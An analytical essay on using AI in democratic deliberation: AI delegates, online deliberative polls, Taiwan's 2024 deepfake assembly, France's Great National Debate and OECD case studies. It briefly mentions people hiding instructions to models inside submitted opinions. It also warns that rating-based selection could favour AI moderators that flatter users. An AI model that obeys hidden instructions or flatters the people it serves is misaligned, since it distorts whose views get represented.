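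People in this experiment kept learning even when an agent represented them. Their own preferred budgets moved by an average of 13.9 points, slightly less than the 15.4 points when they took part themselves. This suggests that using a delegate need not freeze a person's views before they have heard the other side, which is one objection to delegates. But these participants followed the process closely enough to rate it three times along the way, and someone who uses a delegate to save time would probably not watch it.

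The experiment also casts doubt on the promise of equal attention. In 5,947 simulated discussions, Anthis and colleagues found that agents had more influence if they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those that ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of four competing models. Even if every citizen had a delegate, those who knew how to instruct theirs would have more influence. Limits on how often each agent may speak might help, though nobody has tested them. The researchers first asked agents to write policies instead of budgets, but the agents agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the first opportunity.

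Higher stakes would also encourage cheating. Low and Duys say that someone could send several agents to Habermolt or give one an extreme position to pull the result their way. Gudiño-Rosero's *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) studies attacks in which people hide instructions to the model inside an opinion. At a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, 57 specialists voted on statements about AI and democracy. According to Existential Hope's *Supercooperation* (2026), the statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they face real political incentives.

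### Can people check their delegates?

Low and Duys make their best case for delegates with everyday examples, such as a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase. Most tenants will not attend, so without a delegate, even an imperfect one, they would often have no voice. But people who never attend meetings may not sit down for an interview with an AI either. Studies by Gudiño and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues also found that models were worse at representing people with less education, who already tend to take part less in politics.

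The obvious safeguard is to have people approve what their delegates do. Team Mirai, a Japanese party that won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, does something similar. A citizen describes a problem to a chatbot, which asks questions and drafts a proposal. The party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms it. This works well because the citizen chose the subject and already knows about it.

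If citizens had to approve everything, they would face the same problem that delegates are meant to solve. Spending five minutes on each of the 9,000 bills in Hidalgo's example would take a citizen 750 hours, or about an hour a day for two years. Checking only the 300 or so that became law would take 25 hours, but five minutes per law is only long enough to see how the delegate voted and too short to understand the law.

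A citizen could instead check a random sample. If a delegate is wrong 15 per cent of the time, checking 50 votes would show its error rate to within about ten points. That would expose a very bad delegate but leave most individual mistakes uncorrected. The delegate could also ask for help only when it is unsure, but Claude's consistency makes its mistakes harder to flag this way, because it gave most of its wrong answers five times out of five. Habermolt already sends its users one doubtful item a week, which few of them correct. Its deliberations decide nothing, so people might check more carefully if a law depended on them.

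Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, would rather use AI to make it easier for people to deliberate themselves than to replace their choices with a machine's. This would preserve the civic education that Mill valued, whereas Low and Duys accept that sending an agent could let people's skills in argument decay. But easier participation still takes time, so it would help mainly with the few issues a person cares about most.

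### Mandate, judgement and removal

Elected representatives get their authority from an election that their opponents could also have won. An AI delegate that only predicts what people want has no such authority, however accurate it is. An estate agent may know exactly which house a client would choose, but still can't buy it without the client's permission. A citizen could give a delegate that permission, and this mandate would in one way be stronger than a member of parliament's, since members also represent people who voted against them. But it would cover only the citizens who gave it, so a chamber of delegates would have no claim to make laws for everybody else.

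An AI delegate would struggle to meet Pitkin's standard of independent judgement and good explanation. If it sticks to its user's recorded views, it cannot respond to a new argument, but if it changes its position, it relies on the judgement of a model that a company trained. It can write an explanation, but Gudiño and colleagues note that researchers do not fully understand why a model picks one proposal over another, so the explanation may not give the real reason.

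Dependence on the company matters more as more people use the same model. If every delegate shared an error as large as Claude's 3.1 points, it could reverse a two-way vote of 53 to 47. Hidalgo's open market would spread this risk across several companies, but different models can have the same tendencies. Some Habermolt users ran their agents elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, and those agents' opinions were just as similar to one another, with a similarity of 0.747.

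A user can switch off an AI delegate in seconds, while voters may wait years to replace a politician, but the user has to notice a problem first. Journalists and rival candidates search for a politician's mistakes, whereas nobody except the user has much reason to read one private delegate's votes. Publishing all the votes would let outsiders look for patterns, but it would also expose everyone's political opinions, as the German Pirates found with their named votes. If the fault lies in the model, switching off one delegate leaves the others that use the model running, and citizens cannot vote out the company that built it.

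## Random samples deliberating online, and open consultations of everyone

To hear from citizens between elections, a parliament can ask a few hundred people chosen by lot to deliberate, or invite the whole country to contribute. As Fishkin's trilemma predicts, choosing by lot sacrifices mass participation, while open consultations usually lack deliberation. Both methods let people speak for themselves instead of having software represent them, and governments have already tried both nationally.

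### How a deliberative poll works online

In Fishkin's deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the population, have its members deliberate, and then survey them again. A control group answers the same questions at the same times without deliberating, which shows how far opinions would have changed anyway.

Participants used to travel to a single venue, but they can now meet by video on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Fishkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*. Everyone receives briefing papers that set out proposals with arguments for and against each. The software puts people into groups of about ten and runs the meeting. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue and gets 45 seconds, so in an hour each of ten people could speak eight times. The software also prompts people who have said little, steps in when someone is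 uncivil and transcribes the discussion. Group members vote on whether they have covered a proposal well enough to move on. Each group also chooses two questions for a panel of experts, who answer in a session that all the groups attend.

The need for human moderators is one of the main obstacles to large-scale online deliberation. *Reason against the machine?* (Shortall, Itten and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on mass online deliberation, cites an estimate of one moderator for every 20 users. At that ratio, a discussion among a million people would need 50,000 moderators. Participants have rated an automated platform at least as highly as events with human moderators.

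### A national experiment on climate policy

In 2021 NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, recruited 962 Americans to spend a weekend discussing climate and energy in 104 online groups. Another 661 people formed the control group. Both samples answered 72 policy questions in early August and again in late September.

The deliberators' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, and almost all the changes favoured doing more about climate change. On many questions, support for action among Republicans rose from about 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. Democrats became more supportive of new nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a fixed 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas. The deliberators moved significantly further than the control group on 22 of the 27 questions that had divided the parties most sharply.

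The researchers call this depolarisation, which they define as the parties' average positions moving closer together. It doesn't matter which party moves, and here it was mostly the Republicans. A stricter test of consensus is majority support in both parties, and several proposals met it only after the weekend.

The control group did nothing between the surveys, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the conversation, the experts and the briefing papers, and can't show which of them changed people's minds. Reading the papers alone might have moved people just as far. The balance of those papers also matters a great deal, because nearly every change was in the same direction. The organisers say the papers were balanced, and the results are consistent with people having learned something. Deliberators became more likely to accept factual statements about climate change, and those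 whose beliefs and worries increased most also moved furthest on policy. But the surveys measured beliefs and policy views at the same time, so some people may have adjusted their beliefs to suit a new position. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some evidence that the conversation itself contributes, since it links opinion change after deliberation to people taking up well-reasoned arguments.

A third survey in October 2022, just before the congressional elections, found that deliberation had a lasting effect on how people connected policy with voting. Deliberators who thought climate important were much more likely to want the Democrats to control Congress than deliberators who did not. In the control group, views on the importance of climate made hardly any difference. The survey found no such contrast for crime or the state of democracy, which the groups had not discussed. The Democrats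 did not clearly gain overall, because deliberators who still thought climate unimportant were less likely to support them than similar people in the control group.

### Online and face-to-face sessions

The best comparison is a face-to-face deliberative poll from 2019, which brought more than 500 American voters together for three days. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found that this poll also drew the parties closer on the most divisive questions. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed the participants for about a year and found large effects on turnout and voting.

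So meeting online seems to produce the same kinds of change as meeting in person. The two experiments can't show whether it produces as much change, because they took place two years apart and the earlier one covered five policy areas instead of one. A proper test would randomly assign people to meet online or in person. Shortall and colleagues report reasons to expect a difference. People who can't share a physical space lose social cues, and they may feel less empathetic and less accountable for what they say.

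According to Stanford's CDDRL in *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, most participants in the face-to-face experiment eventually went back to their earlier policy views. They may have forgotten the arguments, or returned to friends and news sources that repeated the old ones. If a government acts on a sample's considered opinion, the sample itself may therefore no longer hold that opinion a year later.

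### Taiwan's assembly of 2024

In early 2024, scammers were filling social media in Taiwan with deepfake advertisements, which used AI-generated images and videos of real people. Tang, then digital minister, has said that Taiwan's commitment to internet freedom ruled out top-down censorship, so the government asked the public what to do.

Text messages to 200,000 random mobile numbers drew 1,760 valid replies, according to *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. On 23 March, 447 people met in 44 groups on the Stanford platform for an afternoon. They watched two short videos, discussed policy options and put questions to AI scholars.

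Tang describes these people as statistically the same as the wider population. The organisers balanced the sample by gender, age and place of residence, but fewer than one in a hundred of the people they contacted had replied. Those who answer a government message about AI are probably more interested in it than their neighbours of the same age. The organisers also gave 12 of the 44 groups to people who work in digital jobs.

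Opinions hardly moved in the poll described in Participedia's *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (2024). The share of participants who wanted large platforms to use new technology to identify AI-generated content rose 2.6 percentage points, to 89 per cent. About 85 per cent supported stronger self-regulation by platforms. Participants answered factual questions better afterwards and found the subject more complicated than they had expected.

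The cabinet proposed an anti-fraud bill that spring, and parliament passed it in July. The bill barred online platforms from carrying fraudulent advertisements and required them to disclose when an advertisement used a deepfake of a person. In its account, the ministry says the measure met public expectations but does not trace any clause to the participants. None of the four official discussion topics mentioned fraud or advertising, though Tang later described these as the focus. The law also imposes duties on platforms, which fits poorly with the assembly's support for self-regulation, although some participants had asked for government oversight and heavy fines. The assembly probably made the bill easier to defend and may have had little other effect on it.

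In April the ministry also discussed the results with large international technology companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to Taiwan's new AI evaluation centre.

### France's Great National Debate

In early 2019, President Emmanuel Macron invited everyone in France to take part in a two-month consultation on taxation, public services, the environment and democracy. He was responding to the Yellow Vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax the previous autumn.

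| Kind of contribution | Number |
|---|---|
| Submissions to the government website | 1.9 million |
| Local meetings | about 10,000 |
| Grievance books kept in town halls | 18,847 |
| Letters and emails | 16,874 |
| Comments left at stands in stations and post offices | 5,400 |
| Regional assemblies chosen by lot | 21, with about 1,400 people in all |

About half a million people went to the local meetings, and between 500,000 and 1.5 million contributed online. Landemore conservatively estimates that 1.5 per cent of the population took part.

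Most of this was not deliberation, because the website let people answer the government but not one another, and the local meetings had no trained facilitators and were usually chaired by people who had appointed themselves. Landemore observed some of the meetings and saw the usual hierarchies of age, gender and race take over. Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers were overrepresented, and few of the working-class people from the edges of towns who had started the protests came. Some of the government's critics held their own "True Debate", which drew about 45,000 people.

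Self-selection can distort even an enormous consultation. Suppose 40 per cent of a country's 50 million adults support a tax cut. If 3 per cent of supporters and 1 per cent of opponents take part, there will be 600,000 supporters and 300,000 opponents in the consultation, and the result will be 67 per cent support. Doubling both participation rates would not change that figure. A true random sample of 962 people would usually land within about three points of 40 per cent. In practice, people can refuse an invitation, so real samples fall between these two cases, and Taiwan's low response rate made its assembly more like France's open consultation.

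Nobody could read all the French contributions, so the government hired companies to analyse them. Two used automated text analysis on the website submissions. Three others sorted the remaining material with tree diagrams, which place widely shared ideas on the trunk, competing ones on the branches and unusual ones on the leaves. Landemore says this work did not involve AI, but the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* (2026) says a program called Arlequin AI analysed and clustered the contributions. The two may be using the term "AI" differently. Landemore thinks the bigger, earlier problem was that the government had no plan for combining the output of self-selected meetings, random assemblies, grievance books and web forms.

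In April 2019 Macron announced income tax cuts worth about five billion euros and promised to protect smaller pensions from inflation. He refused to restore the wealth tax both before and after the debate. The grievance books went into local archives, and in 2025 the National Assembly was still asking the government to publish them.

The regional assemblies had a clearer result. Twelve of the 18 recommended a new democratic body to manage the transition to a greener economy. An organiser told Landemore that this apparently persuaded Macron to set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Its 150 members, also chosen by lot, worked for nine months and made 149 proposals. Macron had promised to pass these on unfiltered, but the government weakened or dropped many. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

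### Landemore's case for rotating assemblies

Landemore thinks the regional assemblies were the best part of the debate and wants far more of them. She argues that a large enough random sample shows what the whole public would think if it had the same chance to deliberate. She points to Ireland, where about two-thirds of a citizens' assembly favoured legalising abortion and about two-thirds of voters agreed in the 2018 referendum. In France, polls found majority support for all but one of the climate convention's 14 main proposals.

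The sociologist Dominique Schnapper objects that the same people might reach a different conclusion if someone else spoke first. Landemore replies that the regional assemblies agreed with one another. Their agreement is suggestive, but the assemblies were not independent. On the first evening, each saw an hour-long presentation of the national debate's provisional results, which may have pointed them towards the same ideas, though Landemore doubts that it had much influence. Running several assemblies on the same question, with separate samples from the same population and no shared summary, would provide better evidence.

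She also imagines dividing all 67 million French people into assemblies of 100 and reshuffling them until everyone has met everyone else. Each round would introduce a person to 99 others, so at one round a week the process would take about 13,000 years. She accepts that the ideal is out of reach and suggests that mass deliberation could count as legitimate if 10 to 15 per cent of the population took part. That would still require at least 67,000 assemblies. The rotation could stop when people were no longer hearing anything new.

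AI could make such a scheme more practical. Landemore would have it moderate discussions, translate, check facts and group similar arguments. It could also detect when assemblies start repeating themselves and carry promising ideas from one to another. She acknowledges that a program looking for contagious ideas might spread prejudice, and suggests that an ethics committee review what it picks. That committee would have considerable power over what millions of people discussed.

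Landemore's other design, taken from the Russian engineer Cyril Velikanov, is closer to the Great National Debate. Hundreds of thousands of volunteers would share one online space, where algorithms would group their proposals and send them to randomly chosen participants to evaluate. Landemore prefers assemblies because she worries that most participants would scroll through comments without answering anyone, and that the volunteers would not resemble the public.

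### Lafont's objection

In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), Cristina Lafont objects to letting a random sample decide for everyone else. The sample resembles the public at first, but deliberation changes its members' opinions, which may no longer match the public's by the end. If the government follows their advice, all other citizens have to accept the judgement of people they did not elect, cannot question and cannot remove. Lafont calls this blind deference. For example, a Republican who stayed at home during the climate experiment had no particular reason to adopt the views of the Republicans who took part.

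A sample whose views stayed the same does not easily answer the objection. If 89 per cent of participants want AI-generated content identified after an afternoon's discussion, and nearly as many wanted it before, the government could have learned much the same thing from an ordinary poll. An assembly is most informative when discussion changes its members' minds, but that is also when they least represent people who did not take part.

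*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* offers three replies, one of which is that the sample shows what the whole public, including the people who were not chosen, would think under good conditions. That makes the result valuable evidence, but people can't be bound by a choice they would have made in a debate they never attended.

Another reply to the charge of blindness is to publicise the sample's reasons so that other citizens can judge them. This answers the charge if people listen, but Fishkin and colleagues concede that on highly polarised issues, hearing about other people's deliberation may change little and can even backfire. Shortall and colleagues cite evidence that the wider public processes the same information quite differently from an assembly's members.

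The last reply is to let everyone deliberate. In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed Deliberation Day, on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. Automated moderation removes much of the cost, but millions of people would still have to be willing to give up the time. This reply comes closest to Lafont's view that democracy needs better deliberation among the public at large. But she doubts that open online platforms can provide it, because they attract trolls and leave each person less time to be heard. She suggests, among other things, letting citizens challenge laws in court to force a public debate about them. Landemore finds this surprisingly elitist, because judges would do most of the deliberating.

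Her objection is strongest against an assembly whose decisions are binding. If a parliament hears the assembly's advice, can reject it, and publishes the reasons for its decision, citizens can still hold the parliament responsible.

Some organisers have tried to combine a random sample with an open consultation. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, describes a project in which a 120-member citizens' assembly worked alongside a website where hundreds of thousands of people could submit proposals, vote on them and comment on the assembly's drafts. The interior ministry received 15 recommendations in September 2024. Opening the drafts to comment lets people outside the assembly object before its advice is final. But the people who comment are self-selected, so the assembly has to treat their comments as arguments to consider, not as a measure of public opinion.

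### Fifty uses of AI in public participation

Governments have most often used AI to help officials read what citizens send them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, studied 50 cases from 22 countries and sorted them into nine types. According to a summary published by Bertelsmann Stiftung, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), fifteen tools analysed contributions, nine were chatbots that guided people through a process, and eight translated. Each of the other types, which include moderating comments and running discussions, had between two and four cases. The researchers found the cases by desk research and say the results do not generalise to other uses of AI in participation. Most of the cases were pilots or one-off projects, according to the OECD's executive summary, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen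 Participation*.

The evidence that these tools work varies a great deal in quality.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Cambridge, in England, spent about half as long analysing residents' comments | An estimate by the council's own team |
| Consult, a British government tool, identified themes in responses to a Scottish consultation, but struggled to spot missing ones | Tests by the unit that built it |
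| Consult would save £20 million and 75,000 hours a year | A projection that assumes every national consultation uses it |
| Recommendations and summaries reduced information overload on Decide Madrid | An experiment in 2021, which also found that the summaries needed more work |

All of these concern time and convenience. None shows that a government made a better decision or that people felt better represented.

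The OECD's advice to governments is sensible, but it rests more on judgement than on these results, because the 50 cases did not test its recommendations. It recommends that governments disclose when they use AI, keep low-tech alternatives for people with limited digital access, train officials and involve citizens in decisions about the tools. Among the risks it lists are bias, invented content, exclusion, public resistance and not using AI where it would help.

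Enríquez and colleagues are more explicit about the difference. They call their position normative and accept that the studies they review show only that some of these tools can succeed in carefully designed settings, not that they succeed consistently in ordinary use. In one experiment they review, by Lisa Argyle and others, a language model suggested more considerate wording to people arguing about politics. The conversations improved, but nobody's policy views shifted. In another, by Enríquez, a chatbot that asked people to explain their own arguments, without offering new ones, made their positions less extreme. Other researchers found that showing people accurate charts of what their opponents believed increased agreement between the parties.

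Enríquez and colleagues draw four principles from these findings. AI should protect people's freedom to choose, encourage respect, give everyone an equal voice and support active citizens rather than replace them. They say these principles are necessary and sufficient for AI that serves democracy, a philosophical claim that no experiment could establish. One of their warnings has firmer support from experiments in which people saw a chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased and one that disagreed as biased, although the two were equally slanted. A platform that chose its AI moderator by user ratings could therefore end up with one that flatters people.

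In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Noveck argues that any automated summary of public input determines what officials will see. She asks for standards that a government could check, requiring summaries to be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, link to the original comments, and give contributors a way to challenge them. Such checks could reveal the neglect of unusual opinions that Zhu and colleagues measured in AI summaries.

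Noveck also wants consultations to be clearly connected to real decisions, which better software cannot achieve. In the OECD's 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a lower share than two years earlier. The OECD concludes that AI cannot fix this disconnect between consultations and decisions.
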